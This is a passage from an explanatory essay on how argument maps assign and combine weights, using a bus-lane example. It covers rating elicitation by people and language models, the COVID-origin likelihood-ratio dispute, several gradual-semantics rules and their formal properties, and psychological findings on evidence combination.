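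To fix this, Oren and Yun ask for the final judgment instead. Each person gives an interval for how acceptable an argument is, all things considered, and software works out initial weights that could have produced it. In their simplest example, argument *a* attacks argument *b*, and the combination rule divides *b*'s initial weight by 1 plus *a*'s final score. If a person puts *a* between 0.8 and 1, *b* can't end above 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56, even if it starts at 1. So if they put *b* between 0.4 and 0.7, the software trims the top of that interval to 0.56. If they put *b* between 0.6 and 0.7, no initial weights fit both answers. The software then lowers the bottom ends of the intervals until some weights fit, and tries to keep the total change small. Users can set a penalty for changing each argument's interval, so that some ratings move less than others.

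Oren and Yun tested the method on 40 random graphs of each size from 4 to 14 arguments, with no human raters, so nobody knows yet whether it helps people give better answers. The method handles attacks but not supports, so it would need extending before anyone could use it on the bus-lane map. A person can also give intervals that are consistent with each other but all wrong.

The recovered weights also depend on the combination rule. If a rater thinks con C should have a strength of 0.3 after an attack of 0.5, DF-QuAD implies an initial weight of 0.6, while the rule in Oren and Yun's example implies 0.45. A third rule, which also penalises an argument for the number of its attackers, implies 0.75. The rule also affects the final strength that a given initial weight produces, so a rater who doesn't know which rule the software uses can't predict the effect of a weight. *Abstract Weighted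 Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (Libman, Oren and Yun, 2024) gives an example in which an argument with an initial weight of 0.92 ends at 0.58, 0.38 or 0.17, depending on the rule.

Debate sites average the ratings of many users, which should cancel some individual errors but not differences in what users think they are rating. One resident may give pro A 0.9 because they are sure the city took the measurements, and another may give it 0.3 because a pilot proves little. The average of 0.6 looks like a compromise, but the two residents may agree on both points.

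The averages can also rest on very few votes. The collection of 47,219 Kialo claims had about five votes per claim. If five people vote on a scale of 0 to 4 and one of them switches from 1 to 4, the average rises by 0.15 once rescaled to 0 to 1. That change to pro A would raise the bus-lane root from 0.56 to 0.61, even if nobody voted strategically.

### Ratings from language models

A language model can rate hundreds of arguments quickly, but it may give them all nearly the same rating. When Alfano and colleagues prompted a small model for strengths, the answers clustered at about 0.83, give or take 0.05. If every argument in a map is rated 0.83, the root's final score depends only on the starting score and the layout of the arguments.

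Zhou and colleagues tested whether more elaborate measures of a model's uncertainty would give better weights. They used 500 claims from each of three datasets: TruthfulClaim, about common falsehoods, StrategyClaim, which requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim, from medical exam questions. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o-mini) wrote the arguments. The maps had one or two layers of arguments, and the root started either at 0.5 or at the model's own estimate, which makes 36 combinations. The team compared four ways to set the arguments' base scores:

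- **Direct prompting:** the model reads the argument and states a percentage.
- **Semantic entropy:** the model writes ten versions of its answer, software groups those that mean the same, and the score is higher when more of them agree.
- **Eccentricity:** software measures how closely ten versions imply one another and how far they spread from a common centre.
- **LUQ:** software averages how far ten versions imply rather than contradict one another.

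| Method | Highest accuracy | Best Brier score | Significant wins over another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 25 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 44 |
| LUQ | 10 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 24 |
| Semantic entropy | 1 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 6 |
| Eccentricity | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 0 |

Semantic entropy has only 24 combinations because it needs internal data that GPT-4o-mini doesn't provide. The accuracy column adds up to 37 because of one tie. In the 11 combinations where direct prompting wasn't the most accurate method, it was never significantly worse than the best one. Its biggest lead was 14.6 percentage points, with GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulClaim (76.4% against 61.8%), and its biggest deficit was 2.8 points.

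So asking the model is a reasonable default, but its percentages may still be wrong. In a map with one pro, one con and a root that starts at 0.5, the claim counts as true under DF-QuAD whenever the pro has the higher rating. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same verdict as 0.3 and 0.1, so accuracy depends only on which argument the model rates higher.

The Brier scores are a fuller test, and the results are weaker. In 11 of the 36 combinations, all with Llama or Gemma, direct prompting scored worse than 0.25, which is what a method would get by answering 0.5 every time. GPT-4o-mini always did better than 0.25, with scores from 0.135 to 0.225.

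The comparison also put the other methods at a disadvantage. Their raw outputs weren't on a scale from 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. This gives about half of the arguments a score below 0.5, even if nearly all of them are good. The team accepts that this conversion probably hurt the results. The three methods also measure how consistently a model repeats itself, but a model could consistently repeat an irrelevant argument. The team ran each combination only once and used small models from 2024, so the methods might rank differently with stronger models.

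### The case for equal weights

If good weights are hard to get, perhaps mapmakers should give every argument the same weight. The best support for this comes from research on prediction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared two kinds of formula for predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's grades. A "proper" linear model uses the weights that best fit past cases, as regression does, while an "improper" one gets its weights some other way, such as by making them all equal. Dawes found that even improper models predicted better than experts' intuition, and called equal weighting "quite robust".

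In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) retells Dawes's formula for a couple's happiness, which subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

In *Model complexity*, Collins attributes much of this success to the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased because some predictors matter more than others. But fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample, which can do more harm than the bias when the sample is small.

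The result depends on every predictor having some validity for the outcome and on the predictors being on comparable scales, according to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013). Each predictor must also have the correct sign, since a formula for marital happiness that added arguments and subtracted sex would be useless. Someone also has to measure the outcome to check whether equal weights work. Harford advises asking couples how happy they are before asking them to count how often they argue and have sex, in case the counting changes their answer.

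Many argument maps fail these conditions. A con that a model wrote only because the prompt required one has no validity, and a pro filed as a con has the wrong sign. A one-off decision may have no outcome to measure until it is too late. Because each map has its own arguments, maps cannot all be compared on the same two counts, as couples can. Equal weights would also treat the roadworks, once confirmed, as no more important than the lane's Sunday hours.

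Default weights also make the splitting problem worse. With every argument at 0.6, the bus-lane root is 0.62. If someone then enters the pilot as two arguments and each automatically gets 0.6, the root rises to about 0.67.

Still, Dawes's finding is a good reason not to argue over whether the pilot deserves 0.6 or 0.65. It also suggests an easy test for a team that has mapped many claims with known answers. The team can rescore all its maps with equal weights and compare the Brier scores. The original ratings were worth collecting only if they produced better scores than equal weights did.

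### Likelihood ratios and the origin of COVID-19

Likelihood ratios have a clear meaning, so they avoid the confusion between truth, relevance and popularity. But analysts can still choose very different ratios for the same evidence, as they did in the well-documented dispute over whether the COVID-19 virus spread naturally from animals or leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan.

Saar Wilf's website Rootclaim judges contested questions by multiplying likelihood ratios, and it favoured a lab leak as the origin of Covid-19. Wilf staked $100,000 on a debate with Peter Miller, who argued for a natural origin, and two judges decided for Miller. *Practically-A-Book Review*, by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the calculations of the debaters, the judges, Alexander himself and Daniel Filan, who also watched the debate. One item in the calculations was that the first officially confirmed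 cases were at the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold wild animals.

| Analyst | Ratio for the market cases | Overall odds |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | 4,000 to 1 for natural origin | about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for natural origin |
| Judge Eric | 2,000 to 1 for natural origin | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
| Judge Will | 1,000 to 1 for natural origin | 285 to 1 for natural origin |
| Alexander | 500 to 1 for natural origin | 17 to 1 for natural origin |
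| Filan | about 330 to 1 for natural origin | 25 to 1 for natural origin |
| Wilf | 2 to 1 for natural origin | 530 to 1 for a lab leak |

Miller argued that about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, so a leaked virus that surfaced at random would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing there first. Wilf replied that seafood markets are far from random places for an outbreak to surface. In several places that had been free of COVID, the next known outbreak began at a seafood market. Alexander started with a ratio of 10,000, divided it by 4 because the market was only part of the opportunity for natural spread in Wuhan, and then by 5, partly because Wilf disagreed so strongly.

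Changing this one weight can reverse the verdict. If Alexander had used Wilf's ratio for the market and kept all the others, the result would have gone from about 94% for a natural origin to about 94% for a lab leak. Wilf makes the same point in a reply included in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

Part of the disagreement was about what the numbers should include. Wilf had moderated Rootclaim's ratios to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning. He gave the example of a DNA match that an innocent person would have by chance only once in a billion times. A laboratory mix-up or planted evidence is far more likely than that, and if these produce a false match once in 10,000 cases, the ratio for guilt can't be much above 10,000. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that the judges had in effect averaged these cautious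 numbers with Miller's extreme ones, which favoured Miller. The judges denied that their verdicts rested only on the calculations.

Too much caution also produces absurd results. Alexander imagines 100 far-fetched reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who is only 99% sure that each is false, and treats them as independent, would put the chance of sunrise at about 37%.

Miller's overall odds deserve less weight than the others in the table. According to Astral Codex Ten, Miller gave them to mock odds of 700 million to 1 that Wilf had mentioned in the debate without adjusting for error. Alexander later apologised for printing Wilf's adjusted figures beside Miller's unadjusted ones. Without Miller, the highest and lowest results still differ by a factor of about 700,000. Among the four people who weren't debaters, the factor is nearly 80.

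More formal statistics haven't settled the matter. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, reached odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak by multiplying four ratios:

- 2.3 for the outbreak starting in China
- 20 for it starting in Wuhan, given that it started in China
- 27 for the pattern of early cases with no known link to the market
- 12 for the pattern of cases among the market's vendors.

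Levin put the chance of the outbreak starting in China at 43.6% if it came from a lab leak and 19.4% if it had a natural origin, a ratio of about 2.25, which Levin rounds up to 2.3. The ratio for the vendors is harder to reconcile with the debate. Levin modelled when and where the vendors fell ill and found that this made a lab leak more likely, while both judges had treated the fact that the first known cases were at the market as very strong evidence for a natural origin. The two items aren't identical, but both concern the market.

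In *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) answered "I don't know" when asked about Levin's paper. He thought the likelihoods were a bigger obstacle than the priors, because analysts choose which facts count as data and because "lab leak" and "natural origin" each cover several stories. For example, a lab leak could have involved a wild virus or an engineered one, and the two make different evidence likely.

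The bus lane has the same problem. The pilot's likelihood ratio of 3 came from pilot success rates of 90% for lanes that work and 30% for lanes that fail, but a lane can fail in different ways. Suppose pilots succeed 60% of the time when the benefit fades after a few months, and 10% of the time when the design is bad. The ratio is then 1.5 against a fading benefit and 9 against a bad design. The combined ratio is 3 only if 40% of failures come from a fading benefit. Two planners who agree on all the pilot success rates could still use different ratios because they expect different kinds of failure.

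Experts on the virus don't agree on its origin either. Levin notes that 156 virologists wrote in 2023 that a natural origin had the strongest supporting evidence. Weissman (2026) argues that cases were fairly widespread before the first known ones at the market, and considers a lab origin much more probable.

The people who did the calculations didn't fully trust them. Alexander's first attempt contained errors and put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999%, but Alexander planned to ignore that result and keep believing it was about 90%. Judge Will wrote that such methods maximise "legibility, not objectivity" and tend to hide the intuitive part in the choice of data and values.

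Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they independently reach similar answers. Mapmakers can test weights the same way, by having several people rate each argument separately and comparing their numbers before averaging them. Where the numbers differ as widely as the analysts' did over the market, the raters can check whether they were answering the same question and then look at the evidence again. Close agreement is less informative if the raters all learned about the subject from the same source, as the judges, Alexander and Filan did when they watched the same debate.

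## Combining the weights into one score

Even when everyone agrees on the arguments and their ratings, a map's score depends on the combination rule. In the bus-lane map, the pilot has a rating of 0.6, the planners' forecast 0.3 and the neighbouring town 0.6, and the root starts at 0.5. DF-QuAD combines these numbers into a score of 0.56, but other rules give scores from 0.50 to 0.67.

### Six rules on the same map

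Most rules work in two steps. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) sets out these steps for several rules side by side. The first step, aggregation, reduces all the pros and cons to one number, which is positive when the pros outweigh the cons. The second step, influence, moves the root away from its starting score by an amount that depends on that number. DF-QuAD aggregates by multiplying, gets 0.12, and moves the root 12% of the way from 0.5 to 1.

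Quadratic energy, which Potyka introduced in 2018, aggregates by adding the pros and subtracting the cons. For the bus-lane root, the pros total 0.9 and the cons 0.6, so the net support *z* is 0.3. The influence step converts this to *h* = *z*²/(1 + *z*²), which is 0.09/1.09 ≈ 0.083. For a starting score *b*, the final score is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *h* when the pros are ahead and *b* − *b* × *h* when the cons are ahead. The root therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.541. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) compares the rule to forces on an object. Supporters push the score towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and something like gravity pulls it back to where it started. Alfano and colleagues used this rule for their carbon-tax claim, which went from 0.7 to 0.712. DF-QuAD would have given 0.76.

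Two other rules start from the same net support of 0.3 and differ only in the influence step. The Euler-based rule, 1 − (1 − *b*²)/(1 + *b* × e^*z*), gives 0.552. The MLP-based rule, from Potyka's *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (2020), is named after the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. It adds the net support to the log-odds of the starting score and converts the total back to a score, which gives 0.574.

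A strongest-argument rule compares only the best pro with the best con. Both have a score of 0.6, so the root stays at 0.50 and the planners' forecast makes no difference. The crudest method is to report the share of arguments that are pros, which is two out of three. This method ignores the ratings and the starting score.

| Rule | What it does with the ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest argument only | compares 0.6 with 0.6 | 0.50 |
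| Quadratic energy | adds, then squares the net support | 0.541 |
| Euler-based | adds, then applies an exponential curve | 0.552 |
| DF-QuAD | multiplies | 0.56 |
| MLP-based | adds to the log-odds | 0.574 |
| Share of pros | counts | 0.67 |

The differences can be larger on a lopsided map. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose root claim is that AI's effect on employment remains uncertain. The claim starts at 0.5, with one attacker at 0.9 and supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives 0.19, quadratic energy 0.37 and the Euler-based rule 0.41. The paper lists 0.62 for the MLP-based rule, as a sign that rules can give opposite results. But the paper's own formula for that rule gives 0.35, so all four scores are below 0.5.

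### Why log-odds add

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for a score meant to be a probability. Suppose the council judges that the pilot has a likelihood ratio of 3, the planners' forecast 1.5 and the neighbouring town 1/3. The council has to judge these ratios separately, because no formula can recover them from ratings of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. With even prior odds, the final odds are 3 × 1.5 × 1/3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.60.

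Multiplying the ratios is valid only for conditionally independent evidence. To see why, write *C* for the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ for two pieces of evidence. Bayes' rule for both together is:

odds(*C* given *E*₁ and *E*₂) = odds(*C*) × P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *C*) / P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | not *C*)

If the two are conditionally independent, P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *C*) equals P(*E*₁ | *C*) × P(*E*₂ | *C*), and the same holds for "not *C*". The fraction then splits into the likelihood ratio of *E*₁ times the likelihood ratio of *E*₂. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

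log-odds(*C* given *E*₁ and *E*₂) = log-odds(*C*) + ln(ratio of *E*₁) + ln(ratio of *E*₂)

For the bus lane, the sum is 0 + 1.10 + 0.41 − 1.10 = 0.41, which converts back to 0.60. The pilot and the neighbouring town cancel out, so the score is the same as it would be with the planners' forecast alone.

Quadratic energy also leaves the root's score unchanged when two added arguments cancel each other out. The forecast alone brings the root to 0.541, and adding the pilot and the neighbouring town leaves it there. Under DF-QuAD, the forecast alone gives 0.65, and adding the same pair lowers the root to 0.56. Under the strongest-argument rule, adding the pair returns the root to 0.50.

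Alfano and Greco's team criticize quadratic energy because adding a supporter and an attacker of equal strength leaves a claim's score unchanged. In their example, a claim starts at 1, and two attackers, also at 1, lower it to 0.2. Adding five supporters and five more attackers, all at 1, still gives 0.2. The team objects that the arguments are now almost evenly split, and one version of their replacement rule gives 0.9. The higher score makes sense if it measures how one-sided the debate was, but it is a mistake if the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because new evidence that cancels out is no reason to discount the old evidence.

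They also object that a claim that starts at 1 stays there under the MLP-based rule, however strong its attackers. Bayes' rule has the same consequence, since someone who is completely certain of a claim gives it infinite odds, which no finite likelihood ratio can reduce. Avoiding starting scores of 0 and 1 prevents the problem.

The MLP-based rule can match Bayes' rule. It allows a weight on each link, which it multiplies by the argument's score before adding. If each product equals the logarithm of that argument's likelihood ratio, the two calculations are the same. For the bus lane, link weights of about 1.83 for the pilot, 1.35 for the forecast and −1.83 for the neighbouring town give 0.60.

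The match can fail when an argument is itself attacked. Say a year-long trial has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, because it would look successful 90% of the time if the lane works and 0.09% of the time if it doesn't. Then someone finds a 50% chance that the data are worthless, in which case the trial would look successful 60% of the time either way. The true ratio is now (0.45 + 0.30)/(0.00045 + 0.30) ≈ 2.5, and with even prior odds the probability that the lane works is 0.71. If the map halves the trial's score from 1 to 0.5, the MLP-based rule halves the logarithm of the original ratio, which gives a ratio of about 32 and a probability of 0.97.

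### What the formal properties guarantee

Researchers usually choose a rule by checking its formal properties. *Argumentation for Common Ground* defines the main ones and uses them to choose between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy.

Balance requires an argument with equally strong attackers and supporters to keep its starting score. If its attackers are stronger, its score can't rise, and if its supporters are stronger, its score can't fall. One side counts as stronger only if every argument on the other side can be paired with a separate argument on this side that is at least as strong, and the two sides don't match exactly. Two pros at 0.5 and one con at 0.6 can't be compared this way, so balance allows any score for that map. On the bus-lane map the pros are stronger, so balance rules out only scores below 0.5.

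A scoring rule is monotonic if raising the starting score, strengthening or adding a supporter, or weakening or removing an attacker never lowers the result. It is strictly monotonic if these changes always raise the result. The strongest-argument rule is not strictly monotonic, since adding the planners' forecast to the bus-lane map doesn't change the result. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground*, DF-QuAD is monotonic but not strictly so, and quadratic energy is strictly monotonic.

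Papers disagree on whether DF-QuAD satisfies monotonicity. A table in the paper by Alfano and Greco's team marks it as failing, although the text defines the weaker form of the property. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) reports a proof that DF-QuAD satisfies a weak form, and the formula supports this.

DF-QuAD fails the strict form because it saturates. Once one supporter has a score of 1, further supporters have no effect, and the same is true of attackers. If a map has one pro and ten cons, all with a score of 1, DF-QuAD leaves the root at 0.5, as if the two sides were equal. Quadratic energy gives the root a score of 0.006.

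Duality requires attacks and supports to have mirror-image effects. If every attack becomes a support, every support becomes an attack, and the starting score changes from *b* to 1 − *b*, the final score must change to 1 minus its old value. The Euler-based rule doesn't satisfy this. If a root starts at 0.5, enough support can bring its score arbitrarily close to 1, but no amount of attack can bring it below 0.25, the square of its starting score.

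Researchers also want rules that don't make the score jump when a rating changes slightly, which is why DF-QuAD replaced QuAD. Potyka's technical report makes this requirement precise by limiting how steeply a score can change. Under DF-QuAD, if the root starts at 0.5, changing one direct argument's rating by 0.1 can move the root by at most 0.05. Raising the pilot argument's rating from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the root by 0.035.

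Some questions about how to combine weights have no agreed property to settle them, so designers have to choose one. *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2015) gives two incompatible axioms. One gives priority to the number of attackers, so two weakened attackers harm an argument more than one strong attacker does. The other gives priority to the quality of attackers, so the one strong attacker does more harm.

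Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, give the formulas for three rules that take different sides. These rules use only attacks, and an argument without attackers has a score of 1. Compare a claim that has one unattacked attacker with a claim that has two attackers, each of which has an unattacked attacker of its own:

| Rule | Claim with one strong attacker | Claim with two weakened attackers |
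|---|---|---|
| Card-based (favours number) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| h-categoriser (adds the scores) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max-based (favours quality) | 0.50 | 0.67 |

This choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose the pilot has a weight of 0.6 and there are ten trivial cons weighted 0.1 each. DF-QuAD gives a score of 0.47 and quadratic energy gives 0.43, so the cons outweigh the pilot. The strongest-argument rule gives 0.75, in the pilot's favor.

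Under Bayes' rule, whether several weak cons outweigh one strong pro depends on the evidence. Ten independent cons, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, have a combined ratio of about 0.35. They outweigh a pro with a ratio of 2 but not quite one with a ratio of 3. A council that picks an axiom in advance decides whether the ten cons outweigh the pro before looking at what they are.

### Why good properties don't make a score calibrated

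DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy balance, monotonicity and duality, but DF-QuAD gives the bus-lane map 0.56 and quadratic energy gives it 0.541. If a thousand claims had maps with these same ratings, at most one of the two scores could equal the share of claims that turn out to be true. That share could also be 0.75 or 0.3, because none of the three properties concerns how often claims are true.

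Potyka's technical report demonstrates this more clearly, although it has a different purpose. It adds a "conservativeness" setting to DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, which divides the aggregate before the influence step. DF-QuAD gives the bus-lane root 0.56 at a setting of 1, 0.53 at 2 and 0.512 at 5. Balance, monotonicity and duality hold at every setting, so a user can't rely on them to decide which of these numbers to believe.

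The setting is meant to help with maps that contain loops, where two arguments attack each other and the software has to update scores repeatedly until they settle. Higher settings make it easier to guarantee that the scores will settle, but also keep them closer to their starting values. The bus-lane map has no loops, and neither do most maps in this field.

In *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2024) describe probabilistic argumentation as a related but distinct field, whose strengths must obey the principles of probability, while those of rules like DF-QuAD need not. The properties are still useful for excluding bad rules, since users would be right to distrust software that lowered a claim's score for no reason when they added support. But finding out whether a score of 0.56 means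 a 56% probability requires comparing scores with outcomes. Potyka suggests that the link with neural networks could let researchers learn a map's parameters from data, which could include outcomes. This would require many cases in which the same arguments recur, and most maps are about a single decision.

### Undercutting and explaining away

All these rules treat a con as weight for the opposite conclusion, but some objections only show that an argument's conclusion doesn't follow in the circumstances. The philosopher John Pollock called this undercutting an argument, as distinct from rebutting it, which means arguing for the opposite conclusion. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that reason without suggesting that the object is some other colour.

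"The pilot ran in the school holidays" is an undercutter. It removes a reason to expect shorter journeys, but it isn't evidence that the lane will fail. On a map with only the pilot, DF-QuAD scores the root at 0.80. If the objection is certain and the mapmaker draws it as an attack on the pilot, the pilot drops to 0 and the root returns to 0.5, as it should. If it is drawn as an attack on the root instead, the root drops to 0.30. Software that extracts arguments from a discussion has to get this link right, and a speaker who says "but that was in the holidays" may not make clear which statement they are objecting to.

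Explaining away is a related problem that arises when an observation has two possible causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that roadworks near the pilot route ended just as the pilot began. Journeys would get shorter 90% of the time if the lane works, the roadworks ended, or both, and 15% of the time otherwise. If the lane doesn't work, the pilot succeeds 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of the time. The pilot's success rates are therefore 90% and 30%, as before, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and a successful pilot raises the probability that the lane works from 0.5 to 0.75.

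If the city then learns that the roadworks did end, the ratio becomes 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability falls back to 0.5. If it learns that they didn't end, the ratio becomes 0.9/0.15 = 6, and the probability rises to 0.86. Whether the roadworks ended doesn't affect whether bus lanes work, but it does affect how strong the pilot's evidence is.

Learning that the lane works also changes the probability that the roadworks ended. After the successful pilot, that probability is 30%. If the city later establishes that the lane works, the pilot's success no longer needs another explanation, and the probability returns to 20%. A weighted argument map doesn't make this adjustment, because influence passes only along the arrows, from an argument to the statement it bears on. Potyka's tutorial calls this property "directionality" and notes that it separates these rules from probabilistic methods, where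 influence usually goes both ways. A mapmaker can add the roadworks as an attack on the pilot, but only after noticing them, because the formula doesn't detect missing arguments.

### Reasons whose joint force differs from the sum

Other reasons are sound individually but interact. Prakken (2005), in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning*, proposed three principles for accrual, the combining of several reasons for the same conclusion:

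1. The combination is sometimes weaker than its parts.
2. When the combination applies, its parts no longer count separately.
3. Flawed reasons don't take part.

Prakken illustrates the first principle with jogging. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but a runner may find hot rain less unpleasant than either one alone. Another runner may enjoy it so much that the combination is a reason to go. Suppose a runner named John decides that hot rain is a weak reason to stay at home, and that not having run for two days outweighs it. Under the second principle, nobody should be able to reverse his decision by pointing out that it is raining, because he has already considered the rain.

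In a second example, which Prakken takes from Pollock, two witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when these are false than when they are true. Suppose each witness would report an event 60% of the time if it happened and 30% of the time if it didn't, so each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the event happened, they report independently, so both report it 36% of the time. If it didn't, they coordinate, and both report it 28% of the time. Together, the two reports have a likelihood ratio of 0.36/0.28 ≈ 1.29. With even prior odds, the first report raises the probability of the event to 0.67 and the second lowers it to 0.56.

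No rule that satisfies monotonicity can reproduce this fall if the map shows the second witness as a supporter. Prakken concludes that in general the strength of a combination can't be calculated from the strengths of its parts. Even a better formula than DF-QuAD would have this problem if it received only one number for each reason.

Reasons can also be stronger together than separately, or count only together. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a picnic is a bad idea if the forecast is bad and no friends are around. In one version, the two conditions have scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and "having a picnic" starts at 1. If a mapmaker enters the conditions as separate cons, DF-QuAD cuts the picnic's score to 0.72. But if the conditions are independent and their scores are probabilities, the chance that both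 hold is only 2%. The paper's method avoids this mistake by letting a set of statements attack as a unit.

Probability theory handles all such cases with a table that gives the probability of the claim for every combination of reasons. Prakken describes this as the main alternative to combining separate arguments. Each extra yes-or-no reason doubles the table, so three reasons need 8 rows and ten need 1,024. Prakken prefers to test each reason for flaws and then weigh the surviving reasons together against the opposing set. People argue about witnesses in the same way, discussing each one's reliability before asking what the reliable ones prove together. *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (Prakken, 2019) revises this approach and gives the example of John and Mary, who testify to the same thing. If John was hallucinating, only Mary's testimony should count. With this revision, the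 software doesn't have to build an argument for every subset of the reasons, but someone still has to judge how strong the combined set is.

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is a more radical challenge. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy argues that a consideration that counts in favour of something in one situation can count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, an object's looking red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue. If Dancy is right, it is a mistake to give each reason a base score, which maps define as its strength before the other reasons are considered.

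Defenders of weighing can reply that "it looks red" was only part of the reason, and that the full reason was "it looks red to someone whose eyes are working normally". The full reason always points the same way. This reply works in the drug case but is less practical for a city council, which would have to list everything that could make a pilot misleading.

A better reply keeps the addition but gives up the fixed weights. Bayes' rule doesn't require independence if each likelihood ratio takes the earlier evidence into account. For the second piece of evidence, the ratio is P(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and *C*) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and not *C*). In the witness example, the first ratio is 2. Given the first report, the second witness will agree 60% of the time if the event happened and 93% of the time if it didn't, so the second ratio is about 0.64. Multiplying the two gives 1.29 again. An analyst with ten reasons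 needs ten such ratios rather than 1,024 rows, because only one combination of evidence has occurred. This also works for Dancy's case, since "it looks red" has a ratio above 1 for a sober observer and below 1 for a drugged one.

Raters have to take the arguments in a map in some order and judge what each one adds to those before it, rather than rate each box separately. The order changes the individual ratios but not the correct total. If two arguments interact too closely for anyone to judge the second given the first, it is easier to put them in one box and rate them together.

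Shyam Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016) starts with cases in which each of two reasons loses to an opposing reason but the two together defeat it. Suppose a bus-lane map has two pros at 0.5 and one con at 0.6. DF-QuAD gives 0.575 and quadratic energy 0.569, so the pros win together. The strongest-argument rule gives 0.45, and would still give 0.45 with a hundred such pros. So a theory of reasons can't avoid the difficulties of addition by leaving reasons uncombined, because it would get these cases wrong.

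Heat and rain have no likelihood ratios, because they bear on what to do, not on what is true. In *"Adding Up" Reasons* (2021), Nair argues that probabilistic accounts of evidence can still explain how such reasons combine if reasons are explained in terms of something more basic. If reasons are themselves basic, Nair finds that these accounts solve only part of the problem, though there is hope for the rest. This gives a council another reason to keep the factual claims in a map separate from the question of what to do.

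### How people combine evidence

People don't follow any of these formulas closely when they combine evidence in their heads. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a classic demonstration in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. People are then asked how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

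Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip a ratio of 3/7. Four of the reds cancel the four blues, and the remaining four multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30, so the correct probability is 0.97. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 0.7 and 0.8. The draws are independent and the ratios are known, so the error can't be explained by dependence between draws or uncertainty about the ratios. People's answers were closer to the share of red chips, 0.67, which is also the share of pros on the bus-lane map, than to the correct probability.

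Edwards thought people's main trouble was combining evidence, and proposed that people judge the likelihood ratios and a computer multiply them. A weighted argument map divides the work in a similar way. The case for it is strong if people rate separate items better than they combine them, but it also depends on the computer having the right formula and on the items really being separate.

Many experiments suggest that people average evidence when they should add it. Someone who averages the pilot (0.6) and the planners' forecast (0.3) gets 0.45, and finds the two together less convincing than the pilot alone. This would explain the "dilution effect", which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named in 1981. They found that people made less extreme predictions about a person when the useful information came with irrelevant details, which should make no difference under Bayes' rule.

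Weak supporting evidence can even lower people's belief in a claim. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) gave some participants a weak piece of evidence that a public policy would achieve its aim, and gave others no evidence. Those given the evidence thought success less likely, although other participants judged the same evidence to be supportive. A second experiment ruled out one rational explanation, that people took the weak evidence to be the best available. The researchers also found the effect in bets on the 2010 US congressional elections. They suggest that people focus on the weak cause and forget the other ways the outcome could come about.

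So a resident who reads the planners' forecast may become less confident in the bus lane while the map's score goes up. If the forecast is independent evidence for the lane, the resident's confidence should have risen too. But someone who hears a poor argument from a well-informed advocate may reasonably infer that the advocate has no better one. Monotonicity prevents the poor argument itself from lowering the score, so the map would need a separate con to represent that inference.

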